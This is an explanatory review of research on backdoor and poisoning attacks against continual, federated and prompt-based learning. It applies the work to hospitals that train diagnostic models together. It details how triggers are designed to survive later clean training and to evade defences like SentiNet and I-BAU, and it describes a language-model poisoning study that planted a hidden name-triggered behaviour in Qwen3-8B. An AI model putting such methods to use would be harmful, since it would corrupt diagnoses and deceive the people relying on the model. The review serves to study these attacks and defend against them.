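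In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) replaced the square with a frame too faint to see and extended the attack to models that replay artificial examples. They again poisoned 1% of the last stage's data. When each stage showed the ten digits at a different angle, accuracy on first-stage images with the trigger fell from 87–97% to 10–14% under all five methods they tried. With replay, the attack success rate was at least 98% on both CIFAR-10 and a collection of photographed house numbers. However, the poisoned images in the replay attacks came from the first stage's data, which another hospital would not normally have.

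Both papers showed that a backdoor can enter a model despite these remedies, but not that it lasts, because neither trained the model on clean data after the poisoned stage. Umer and colleagues argued that it would last, since a method that retains what the model has learned also retains any misinformation it learned.

The penalty formula shows when that argument works. Elastic weight consolidation penalises each weight for moving away from its old value, in proportion to its estimated importance *F* and an overall strength λ. Suppose that a single weight *w* carries the backdoor. The poisoned stage left it at 1, and at 0 the backdoor would be gone. The next stage then minimises

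(*a*/2)*w*² + (*k*/2)(*w* − 1)²

The first term represents the new hospital's scans, which pull the weight towards 0 with strength *a*. The second is the penalty, with strength *k* = 2λ*F*. The slope is zero at the minimum, so *aw* + *k*(*w* − 1) = 0, which gives *w* = *k*/(*a* + *k*). If *a* = 1, the weight falls to 0 without a penalty, keeps half its old value when *k* = 1, and keeps 90% of it when *k* = 9.

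Even a strong penalty may only slow the decline. If every later stage pulls equally hard and penalises changes from the value it inherited, each stage keeps 90% of what was left, so 59% remains after five stages and 35% after ten.

A real backdoor could survive better than this for two reasons. First, *a* may be very small. Honest scans do not contain the trigger, so a weight that matters only when the trigger is present has almost no effect on their errors, and little pulls it towards 0. Second, *k* may be large. If the software estimates importance from data that include the poisoned images, it will rate the backdoor's weights as important. If it uses only clean scans, a weight used only by the backdoor gets little protection, but one that also helps with ordinary diagnosis gets a lot.

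In sequential training, the hospital that trains a stage would naturally also estimate how important each weight is, since nobody else has its data. A dishonest hospital could therefore exaggerate the importance of the weights that carry its backdoor. This is an inference from how the method works, not a tested attack.

Replay preserves a backdoor in a different way, by training the model on it again. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that a contaminated memory can expose the model to poisoned examples repeatedly. For example, if the software keeps a random tenth of the 2,000 images from the hospital where 100 were poisoned, it will keep about ten poisoned images and train the model on them at every later stage.

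A more sophisticated way of choosing which scans to store could make a backdoor more likely to survive. The *Stable-Drift* method stores the scans whose internal representations change most when the model adapts to a new hospital. If that adaptation begins to erase a backdoor, the representations of the poisoned scans may change a lot, so the method might store them. Nobody seems to have tested this. Using artificial examples avoids storing the poisoned images, but a generator that has learned from those images could reproduce the trigger.

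Freezing modules is the most direct protection against forgetting, since later training cannot change them. If a module learns a backdoor before the software freezes it, the backdoor stays in that module. The same should hold for frozen prompts. However, a backdoor in a frozen module affects only the images that reach that module. Lin and colleagues tested a design that adds a module at each stage and chooses one module for each new image. They divided CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, into ten stages and poisoned 5% of the images in each. Without any defence, the attack success rate after the last stage was 27.5%, and accuracy on clean images was 89.9%. When they filtered out suspicious images before training each module and corrected the labels of some of them, the attack success rate fell to 0.08%.

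### Where a backdoor can survive

If later training stages change most of a model's weights, an attacker needs the weights that stay the same. To find them, Guo and colleagues first trained a small network on five stages of handwritten digits with each of six methods. Four limit changes to what the model has learned: elastic weight consolidation, the similar synaptic intelligence, learning without forgetting, and context-dependent gating, which switches on different neurons for different stages. The other two use replay. Deep generative replay creates artificial examples, while A-GEM stores real ones and uses them to limit harmful adjustments.

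The weights changed less under the four restraining methods than under the two replay methods. The paper's measure of average change from one stage to the next was 3.93 for elastic weight consolidation and 9.52 for A-GEM. Only elastic weight consolidation kept the early layers relatively stable while the later layers adapted. Under the other five methods, earlier layers changed more than the last one. This is surprising because the early layers of an image network usually detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture, so one might expect them to change less.

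The differences between individual neurons were more useful to an attacker. Guo and colleagues used A-GEM to train a larger network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 in five stages. After the first stage, they picked the 200 neurons that mattered most to what the network had learned, and another 200 at random. Over the next four stages, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. The paper's appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the random neurons may have changed about three times as much as the important ones, rather than seven.

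The important neurons changed little even though A-GEM doesn't penalize changes to them. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between stages. No two stages shared more than 6.4% of the neurons they relied on, so later stages left the first stage's neurons largely unchanged.

### Two attackers, one of whom controls a single stage

Guo and colleagues used this finding to design attacks for two kinds of attacker. In the blind attack, the attacker tampers with the hospitals' training software without seeing any of their data. The altered code adds triggers to some images during training and changes how the model's error is calculated. Every training stage runs this code, so each one can renew the backdoor. Hospitals that train with unmodified software are safe from this attack.

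The latent attack requires control of only one training stage, and the attacker does not tamper with any later stage. The attacker ties the trigger to neurons that the model also needs for its ordinary work, while keeping errors on clean images low. The neurons that matter most to the current skill are largely the ones that change little in later training, so the attacker can choose them without seeing future stages. Later training that preserves the skill then tends to preserve the backdoor too.

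A comparison by Guo and colleagues supports this explanation particularly well. They planted the backdoor in the important neurons in some runs and in random neurons in others. The backdoor began to fail at the second stage when it was in random neurons, but kept working through all five stages when it was in important ones. Its position therefore affected how long it lasted, beyond the effect of the attacker's control over training.

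Tests of the latent attack covered 36 combinations of six methods, two networks and three sets of images (paired digits, scrambled digits and CIFAR-10). The attack success rate was at least 90% in most combinations. The lowest was 82%, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with context-dependent gating. The blind attack did about as well. Against the method called learning without forgetting, the latent attack averaged 90% and the blind attack 92%, compared with 73% to 75% for the standard attacks.

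The attack also worked with less uniform triggers. The researchers took 200 photographs with an orange ball somewhere in the scene, and the ball triggered the backdoor in 86% of cases with learning without forgetting and 82% with generative replay. In a language model that sorted messages by topic, a baseball player's name at the end of a message worked 93.4% of the time on average over ten stages, and 85% in the last. The attack still worked when the researchers introduced it at later stages of the digit tests, where the success rate fell by less than two percentage points per stage on average.

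Some of these successes have little practical importance. On scrambled digits, one of the generative replay models had a clean accuracy of only 26%, too low for any hospital to use. Guo and colleagues grouped the latent attack's results by network and type of remedy, and average clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 5.2% in three of the four groups. They call the loss minimal, but a consortium ought to investigate if a diagnostic model gets that much worse after one hospital's turn. It might, however, attribute the drop to differences in that hospital's patients.

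### Two defences the latent attack evaded

Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack against two defences, in both cases using a ResNet18 model trained on CIFAR-10 with the learning without forgetting method. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most influences the model's answer and copies it onto other images. If the model then gives those images the same answer, the copied part probably contains a trigger. I-BAU searches for small image changes that act like a trigger and then adjusts the model to resist them.

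The attack success rate fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. Clean accuracy fell more, from 83% to 81% and 79% respectively. But the attacker had prepared for each defence. Against SentiNet, the attacker added training that made triggered images look normal on the heat map. Against I-BAU, the attacker trained the model to resist the kind of change that the defence would search for. The result shows that an attacker who knows which check is coming can prepare for it, but it is much weaker evidence about a check the attacker does not expect. The researchers also tested only one combination of network, data and remedy.

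### From small pictures to a chain of hospitals

Guo and colleagues had downloaded models and code in mind, but their latent attacker closely matches a dishonest hospital in sequential training. Each controls one whole stage of training, and honest participants train the model afterwards. This match is an inference from the two descriptions, since Guo and colleagues did not simulate hospitals. It does not extend to pooled training, where a hospital supplies only images and labels and would have to use these alone to make a backdoor persist. In federated learning, a hospital controls its local training, but averaging dilutes the result. A backdoor may still build up as small amounts get past the defences in each round, which researchers call backdoor leakage.

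The experiments also differ greatly from medical use. MNIST digits measure 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs 32 by 32, far smaller than an ordinary X-ray, and no sequence had more than ten stages. More importantly, other researchers got very different results with the same latent attack.

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the attack to graphs, which are networks of linked items such as online posts. It compares two ways of using the finished model. In one, the software gives the model each input's stage, so the model chooses only among that stage's categories. In the other, the model chooses among all the categories it has learned. Lin and colleagues used the second way to test the attack on small photographs with five standard methods.

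| Test of the latent attack | Data | Is the model told the stage? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Digits and CIFAR-10 | Yes | 82–95% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Graphs | Yes | 78–85% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Graphs | No | 3–6% |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No | 9–25% |

The low figures seriously challenge the claim that the latent attack persists in general. In the graph tests, the attack's success depended on whether the model was given the stage, probably because the attacker's chosen answer belongs to the first stage and new training tends to favour later categories when they are also available. Lin and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They poisoned every stage, which should have helped the attacker, but they kept most of the network frozen, trained the standard methods for only one pass through the data, and ran each test once.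 On two datasets with more categories, the attack success rate ranged from 11% to 68%.

A chain of hospitals fits neither case exactly. Every hospital teaches the model the same diagnoses, which favours the backdoor because no new categories displace the attacker's answer. But later hospitals also train the model on the same disease and probably use many of the same neurons, so the small overlap that kept the first stage's neurons stable in CIFAR-10 may not exist here. Those neurons could change more as each hospital adjusts them, or stay as they are because they remain useful. Umer and Polikar's rotated digits imitate this situation better, but their experiment had no clean stage after the attack.

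Li, Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack that survived both of their tests. It poisons only the first stage, and it chooses a trigger for which learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary skill adjust the weights in similar directions. Under certain assumptions, they proved that the error on the backdoor in later stages cannot exceed the sum of four quantities:

clean error after the poisoned stage + forgetting of the first stage + initial gap + drift

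A low error on the backdoor means that the attack still works. The initial gap is the difference, at the time the attacker leaves, between the model's error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's answer, and its error on clean inputs. The drift term grows as the weights move in later stages. The attacker can make the gap small, and a good remedy keeps both forgetting and drift small. When the gap is small, a more effective remedy gives a stronger guarantee that the backdoor will last.

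This matched the experiments, in which the attack success rate stayed above 95% after the last stage with remedies based on replay and penalties, even in a sequence of 35 stages and when the model had to choose among all categories. Average clean accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's and usually much closer, so tests on ordinary inputs would probably not have raised suspicion. The attack relies partly on how information passes between linked items in a graph, which has no direct counterpart in an X-ray model, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for medical images.

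## Can a hospital plant a backdoor using only its own data?

The latent attack requires control of a whole training stage, which a hospital does not have in pooled training. A technician who files scans may be able to alter only the images. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, tested an attacker almost as limited as the technician. This attacker contributes images of a single category, adds a faint pattern to at most 25 of them and leaves every label correct. The attacker never sees the model, the training or anyone else's images.

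In 17 of the 18 main tests, the backdoor still worked on more than 93% of triggered images. None of the images were medical, and the attack suits some hospitals much better than others.

### How a prompt pool works

The attack targets models that learn through prompts, the short lists of numbers that steer a frozen image model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, introduced the basic design, called L2P. It keeps a pool of prompts next to the frozen network. Each prompt has a key, a second list of numbers that determines which images will use it. The software handles a new image in three steps:

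1. The frozen network converts the image into a list of numbers, the query, which summarises what the image looks like.
2. The software compares the query with all the keys and picks the few prompts whose keys match it best.
3. The network processes the image again together with those prompts, and a final layer turns the result into an answer.

Training adjusts the prompts, the keys and the final layer to minimise

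error of the answer + λ Σ distance(query, chosen key)

The first term makes the chosen prompts useful for the images in the current stage. The second moves their keys closer to those images, so that the model will select the same prompts for similar images later. It tends to select other prompts for images that look different, which leaves the earlier prompts largely unchanged and limits forgetting. The pool adds only about 0.1% to the model's size.

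Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PICE* that, even without an attacker, an image may retrieve unsuitable prompts when different diseases look alike or when scanners and institutions differ. Nguyen, Tran and Ho cause this error deliberately. Their trigger changes the query so that it retrieves prompts that lead to the attacker's category. In one test, triggered images consistently matched best with the prompt that ordinary images matched least.

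### What could have stopped the attack

The trigger has to work on images from every participant, but the attacker has images of only one category. Nguyen, Tran and Ho therefore developed the trigger on a stand-in model trained on public photographs as well as the attacker's own images. The public photographs did not need to resemble the other participants' data, because the trigger works by influencing the choice of prompts, and the stand-in selects prompts in much the same way as the real model. When the real model was learning to identify 200 bird species, the attack success rate was at least 99.9% with either of two general photograph collections as the stand-in data. An attacker in a hospital might find a closer match to the other hospitals' data, since large collections of scans are public.

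Later training could also erase the backdoor. To prepare for this, the researchers developed the trigger against a stand-in model that was still learning, so the trigger had to work on successive versions of the model. They compared their attack with Narcissus, an earlier attack that also uses images of only one category but is not designed to withstand further training. On the bird images, Narcissus succeeded between 10% and 58% of the time, depending on the model and the stand-in data. Some of the difference between the two attacks may come from another change to the method, described next, because Narcissus has neither change.

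The last obstacle is that the trigger might be only adversarial noise, a carefully designed pattern that can fool even a model nobody has poisoned. In that case, the poisoned training images contribute nothing, and existing defences against adversarial noise may stop the trigger. The usual way of optimising a trigger encourages this, because it rewards patterns that push the score of the attacker's category far above the others. Nguyen, Tran and Ho scored each category separately, which removes most of that reward.

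They then tried the triggers on models that had never seen a poisoned image. Triggers made in the usual way fooled these models in 34% to 97% of cases, while the new ones never did. This control indicates that the success rates below reflect something the models learned from the poisoned images. It also separates backdoors from adversarial noise, which a hospital might confuse. Adversarial noise requires no dishonest participant, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

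### Twenty-five images, then five

The main tests used ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks, cartoons and other renditions of objects in 200 categories. The researchers divided the categories into 5, 10 or 20 stages, and the attacker supplied one category in the first stage. The 25 poisoned images made up 0.1% of the data. The table shows the attack success rate after the last stage, averaged over images from all the stages. The tests covered L2P and five later designs that also use prompts.

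| Method | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than about one percentage point. The attack also works for a participant who joins late. Its success rate against L2P was slightly higher when the poisoned category arrived in the fourth or last of ten stages than when it arrived in the first. A late participant can therefore corrupt the model's answers on categories it learned from other participants in earlier stages.

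The researchers also tried using fewer poisoned images against L2P and L2P-PGP, with ten stages. Five images, or 0.02% of the data according to the paper's table (0.01% according to its text), were enough for success rates of 92% and 91%. With fewer than five, the rates dropped to 14% and 10%, and with none they were zero. Five is far below the 100 to 500 samples that Abtahi considers typical for medical models.

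The poisoning was less diluted than these percentages suggest. If 25 images are 0.1% of the data, the whole collection has about 25,000 images, or 125 per category. The attacker poisoned about a fifth of an average category, and even the five images were 4% of one. In the bird collection, 25 images were 0.5% of the data, or roughly everything a participant with an average category would supply. An inspector who samples each participant separately would probably draw several poisoned images. Recognising them is harder, because the pattern changes each pixel by at most 6% of the brightness range and the labels are correct.

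### Why CODA-Prompt resisted better

CODA-Prompt differs from L2P in how it uses the pool. Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *CODA-Prompt*, replaced the choice of a few prompts with a blend of all of them:

prompt = Σ *α*ₘ*P*ₘ

Here *P*ₘ is one component of the pool, and its weight *α*ₘ is the similarity between its key and the image's query. Suppose a triggered image has a similarity of 0.9 to the component that carries the backdoor and 0.1 to each of 19 harmless components. Software that picks only the best match would use the backdoor component alone. In the blend, that component supplies 0.9 of a total weight of 2.8, or about a third. Nguyen, Tran and Ho attribute CODA-Prompt's resistance to the continuing influence of the harmless components.

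Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. CODA-Prompt blends its components regardless of the number of stages, yet the attack succeeded on 98% of images after 5 stages and 97% after 10. The number of components per stage may also matter. If the software divided the pool of 100 components evenly, the attacker's stage had 20 in the shortest sequence but only 5 in the longest. The other components would more easily outweigh a backdoor that depends on only 5.

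The stand-in model chose prompts the way L2P does, which Nguyen, Tran and Ho give as the reason L2P was the easiest to attack. An attacker who developed the trigger against a stand-in that blends its prompts might do better against CODA-Prompt. An error rate of 71% is still very high for a diagnostic model. Blending the prompts also does not erase anything, because Smith and colleagues freeze the old components at each new stage.

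Oh and Shin's design for medical images also blends all its prompts by similarity. Its training encourages the model to give new prompts more weight at each stage, which could reduce the influence of an older, poisoned prompt. The design may therefore resist this attack better than L2P, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### One diagnosis or many

In these experiments, every stage introduced new categories, and the attacker was the only source of one of them. Some medical projects are similar. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained models on images of skin, the digestive tract and tissue samples, with new diseases at each stage, although they used small added modules rather than prompts. A specialist centre that supplies all the examples of a rare tumour would be in the same position as the attacker. If it planted a backdoor, the model would report that tumour on any scan containing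 the trigger, whatever the patient had. That could lead to needless treatment or support a false insurance claim, and the patient's actual disease might go unnoticed.

The attacker can only target the category it supplies, so the harm depends heavily on which category that is. A screening programme might contribute only healthy scans, to give the model examples of normal anatomy. A backdoor planted in those scans would make the model classify diseased patients as healthy. In this attack, healthy scans are the most dangerous images to accept from a single source, even though consortia may see them as the least sensitive part of their data.

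Most hospitals treat patients with many conditions, so they would supply scans for every diagnosis in the model. Wang and colleagues call this kind of sequence domain-incremental, meaning that the categories stay the same while the appearance of the images changes from stage to stage. Oh and Shin's eye photographs follow this pattern. A dishonest general hospital would have more targets to choose from, including "clear", and could use its own examples of the other diagnoses to develop the trigger.

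But the hospital would no longer be the only source of images in the target category. Suppose it supplies 2,000 of the group's 100,000 images, as in the earlier example, and ten diagnoses are equally common. Twenty-five poisoned images would then be 12.5% of the hospital's own images of the target diagnosis, but only 0.25% of the group's. In the main experiments, poisoned images made up about 20% of the target category by either measure.

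Honest scans of the target diagnosis would also keep arriving at later stages, and they could change the prompts that the backdoor relies on. But these scans carry no trigger, and the model may rarely select for them the prompt it tends to select for triggered images. Nguyen, Tran and Ho did not test a sequence with repeated categories, so their results cannot show which effect is stronger.

Their success rates also depend on a stronger trigger at the time of use. The researchers used a faint pattern in the training images but made it three times as strong in the images used to test the attack. This is a small extra step for an intruder who edits image files. It may even help the intruder, because anyone who inspects the training data sees only the faint version. But the attacker has to tamper with each patient's scan, and the altered scan is easier to notice than the poisoned training images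 were.

Medical images might be harder or easier to attack than images of artworks and birds. Oh and Shin point out that medical images tend to show the same anatomy from the same angle, with the important differences being subtle changes in colour, texture and lesions. If most scans look alike to the frozen network, adding a small pattern to a scan might be enough to match it to an unusual prompt. But an unusual prompt might also be easier to notice in such a uniform collection, and Nguyen, Tran and Ho suggest watching for unusual prompts. Retraining is a less promising remedy, since it either left the backdoor in place or greatly reduced accuracy.

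### Poison that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which clean data made a backdoor much stronger. This contradicts the common assumption that clean data weakens data poisoning or, at worst, makes no difference. The title refers to the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy increases its power.

Most of their experiments used language models. In the main one, they instructed Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these replies, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German. Next, they mixed the same 5,000 replies with 100,000 number lists the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered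 in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

The longer training does not explain this result. The researchers trained another copy on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, and it still gave no German answers. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate peaked at 59% with 30% poisoned. It was zero when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned.

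This experiment relies on language models' odd ability to pick up a habit from another model's output even when the output does not visibly show it. X-rays come from a scanner, not a language model, so the experiment has no obvious medical counterpart. But the effect also appeared in a test that did not rely on this ability. After training on 600 examples that gave a user named Michael outdated bird names, the model gave Michael 19th-century-style answers about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised this to 72%.

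The experiment closest to diagnosis used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested whether the patch would make the network read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, though none of those digits had appeared in a poisoned image.

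| Clean images added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 of digits 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more of digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Clean images strengthened the backdoor only when they showed the same digits as the poisoned ones. The number of training steps was fixed, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times with the 9,000 clean images and about 38 times without them. The backdoor was therefore stronger when the network encountered the trigger less often. This is a problem for Abtahi's argument, which rests on the number of encounters being what matters.

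### A simple explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. A poisoned example has two features that could account for its unwanted behaviour: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data fit either explanation. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change because the task is the more prominent feature. The model therefore learns little about the trigger. Clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the trigger.

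The share of the behaviour that the model links to the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned examples except for the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists blaming the task and the trigger, and *a* is much smaller than *c*.

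Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The experiments followed this pattern. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500. The formula doesn't explain why another language model, Gemma, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data.

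### Why testing one hospital's data alone can mislead

A cautious consortium might train a trial model on a new hospital's data and accept the data if the model behaves normally. In the German experiment, this check would have missed the backdoor even if the testers had known the trigger, because the backdoor would have appeared only after the consortium combined the new data with the other hospitals' data. Other hospitals' scans of the same organ are the kind of closely matching clean data that had the strongest effect.

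The digit experiment is less worrying in this respect. The network trained without the extra clean images misclassified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, which any basic test would have caught. Adding the clean images removed these errors but also spread the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. A consortium that tested only the combined model would therefore not see the errors, even though the backdoor remained. It would need to test both the hospital's data alone and the combined model, and even then it could miss a backdoor like the German one.

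If a hospital poisons 100 of its 2,000 scans, the other 1,900 provide the contrast, and a trial model might learn the backdoor from that batch alone. The effect is more dangerous when nearly all of a hospital's images are poisoned, or when an auditor picks out the suspicious images and tests them separately. A hospital whose scans all have the same diagnosis cannot be tested this way, because a model trained on only one diagnosis learns to give it every time.

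Other checks examine the images instead of a trial model's behaviour. For example, the filter that Lin and colleagues use looks within each category for a tight cluster of unusually similar images, which a shared trigger can produce. It examines each stage separately, but the new results do not show that it would fail, because clean data from other hospitals would not change how similar the poisoned images are to each other.

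It is also unclear how the effect would work in incremental learning. Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data together, as a host does in pooled training or when it replays old scans. In plain sequential training, the clean scans arrive later, and the experiments did not test whether they could then activate poison that had seemed harmless.

The same process could create a backdoor by accident. If one hospital regularly mislabels a condition and its scanner leaves a distinctive mark on every image, adding correctly labelled scans from other hospitals could cause the shared model to repeat the mistake whenever the mark appears. This would mainly harm that hospital's own patients. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source before mixing data, though they have not tested this. Hospitals could crop out a printed marker fairly easily,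 but differences in contrast or texture between scanners would be much harder to remove.

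## What has been shown on medical data?

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that read skin photographs, CT scans, retinal scans and tissue samples. The attacks succeed most clearly when all the training data are in one place. Results from simulated federations are more mixed, and some of the highest success rates come from models so badly damaged that a hospital would notice at once.

### A trigger with no location

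A white patch in the corner of a scan is easy to spot. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, developed a trigger that spreads across the whole image. Their method uses the Fourier transform, a standard calculation that describes an image as a sum of light and dark waves, from broad to fine. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. Phase carries most of the information about shapes, so the method leaves it alone. It changes only the broadest waves, by mixing in some of the amplitude of an unrelated photograph:

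new amplitude = (1 − *α*) × amplitude of the scan + *α* × amplitude of the photograph

With *α* at 0.15, the altered images look close to the originals.

The main test used a pooled collection of 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses, and the researchers poisoned 10% of the training images. The model classified 99.5% of images containing the trigger as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for an unpoisoned model. The attack worked just as well when the researchers chose an ordinary mole as the target diagnosis, which could cause a melanoma to be missed.

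A plain white patch did slightly better on these images, at 99.9%. The frequency trigger had a clearer advantage on CT scans of 210 kidney patients, where the model had to outline each tumour pixel by pixel. With 30% of the training data poisoned, it made the model label 71% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney. The white patch managed 59%, and a trigger that slightly warps the image only 22%. In a third test, the model looked for visual flaws in endoscopy videos, and the trigger was meant to make it report them as surgical instruments. That worked only 17% of the time, with 20% of the data poisoned. (The videos came from six medical centres, but the researchers pooled them.)

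Many hospitals could not supply doses this large. In the earlier example, 10% of the 100,000-image pool is 10,000 images, five times the dishonest hospital's whole contribution. But in sequential training, the same hospital could reach 10% by altering 200 of its own 2,000 images.

The attack also used as many decoys as poisoned images. These contained traces of other photographs but kept their correct labels. The decoys reduced how often other photographs set off the backdoor from 83% to 7%. An attacker who leaves them out might therefore create a backdoor that goes off by accident, for example when a new scanner changes the broad pattern of light and dark. This is a guess, because the test used photographs and did not examine changes of scanner.

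### Tampering before there is an image

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs an image from these measurements. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into the measurements because an intruder in a scanner could reach only those.

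Crude triggers badly degrade the reconstructed image. A white patch added to the measurements cut a standard similarity score, where 1 means identical, to 0.62. The researchers designed a trigger that strongly affects the diagnosis but hardly affects the reconstruction, which kept the score at 0.98. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, and the poisoned model's accuracy on clean data was 99.2%, compared with 99.8% for an unpoisoned model. The success rate rose from 2.7% at a tenth of the chosen trigger strength to 97.9% at three tenths.

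The data came from 104 COVID-19 cases and 56 normal cases at one imaging centre in Iran. The researchers split the data randomly by image, so slices from the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. That makes the test easier and may explain the nearly perfect accuracy. The paper does not give the share of images that were poisoned.

A compromised scanner would be especially useful to an attacker because it produces both the hospital's training images and its later patients' scans. Comparing the archived image with the one the scanner sent would not reveal the tampering, because the image would already be altered when it left the scanner.

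### Five simulated hospitals and a damaged model

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested federated learning with CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images. They divided each of three public datasets among five simulated hospitals and gave each hospital mostly images of one category. They froze the part of the model that processes images, so the hospitals trained only the final layer.

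They compared four ways of combining the hospitals' models. FedAvg simply averages them. FedProx adds a penalty that keeps each hospital's copy close to the shared model. FedBN averages all layers except those that adjust for differences in the scale of the data. FedPer personalises the model by letting each hospital keep its own final layer.

The table gives rounded results for the strongest of three attack settings. Each cell lists clean accuracy without poisoning, clean accuracy with poisoning, and the attack success rate, in that order.

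| Method | Organs in CT scans | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% → 33.2%; 70.8% | 84.7% → 18.7%; 99.9% | 59.0% → 32.1%; 100% |
| FedProx | 76.1% → 60.7%; 45.7% | 75.5% → 76.1%; 53.6% | 46.0% → 43.8%; 100% |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 44.7%; 47.9% | 72.9% → 41.5%; 61.0% | 41.7% → 41.3%; 99.7% |
| FedPer | 40.8% → 32.7%; 0% | 75.8% → 83.0%; 11.4% | 46.0% → 32.1%; 100% |

Plain averaging produced the highest attack success rates, 99.93% on bowel tissue and 100% on kidney cells. These figures are poor evidence of a hidden backdoor, although Fime and colleagues read them as severe susceptibility to the trigger. If 32% of the kidney cells belong to the attacker's chosen category, a damaged model that gives this answer for every image will score 100% on attack success and 32% on clean accuracy, whether or not it has learned anything about the trigger. Clean accuracy on kidney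 cells was 32.07% at all three attack strengths, and the same for FedPer, which is hard to explain unless the models were giving a constant answer. A hospital that tested such a model on a few dozen ordinary images would reject it.

FedPer's results also need careful interpretation. The attack success rate on the CT scans was 0%, but the model classified only 41% of these scans correctly before any attack. FedPer did well on both measures on bowel tissue, perhaps because the hospitals had almost nothing to exchange. If the image reader is frozen and each hospital keeps its own final layer, a dishonest hospital has no obvious way to pass on a backdoor, but the other hospitals also learn nothing from it. The failure on kidney cells looks like the same collapse as with plain averaging.

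The result for FedProx on bowel tissue is more worrying because the attack is harder to notice. Clean accuracy did not fall at all, and the trigger still worked 54% of the time, so a consortium could easily accept that model. FedProx and FedBN also kept their accuracy on kidney cells while the attack succeeded almost every time, but these models misclassified more than half of the cells even without the attack. They may already have tended to put cells in the attacker's category. To find out, the researchers would need to test the triggered images on an unpoisoned model. The paper also does not report what share of the images they poisoned.

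### Attacking a model whose image reader is frozen

In federated transfer learning, the server first trains an image reader on public data and freezes it. The hospitals then jointly train only the final layers. Freezing might protect the model, because a hospital cannot train the reader to recognise a new pattern. On everyday images, attacks using fixed patches succeeded less than 5% of the time in this setup.

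Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026), in *Let's focus*, got around this with a trigger made of features that the frozen reader already detects. Software finds the region that most influences the model's answer and covers it with a pattern that resembles the attacker's chosen category. The researchers simulated ten hospitals, one of them malicious, using small images from MedMNIST, a public collection of medical benchmarks. They tested a conspicuous trigger and others that blend into the image.

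| Data | Conspicuous trigger: success (clean accuracy) | Most blended trigger: success (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 96.7% (72.4%) | 93.3% (74.8%) |
| Bowel tissue | 83.7% (84.6%) | 65.0% (87.6%) |
| Kidney cells | 77.1% (67.2%) | 65.2% (66.1%) |

These models still worked on ordinary images, which makes the results more convincing than those for plain averaging with CLIP. But the trigger covers the part of the image that matters most for the diagnosis. If someone pastes features of one disease over the signs of another, even an unpoisoned model may change its diagnosis. The medical experiments didn't test an unpoisoned model, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the backdoor and how much from the pasted features. Nguyen, Tran and Ho did run this control for their prompt attack.

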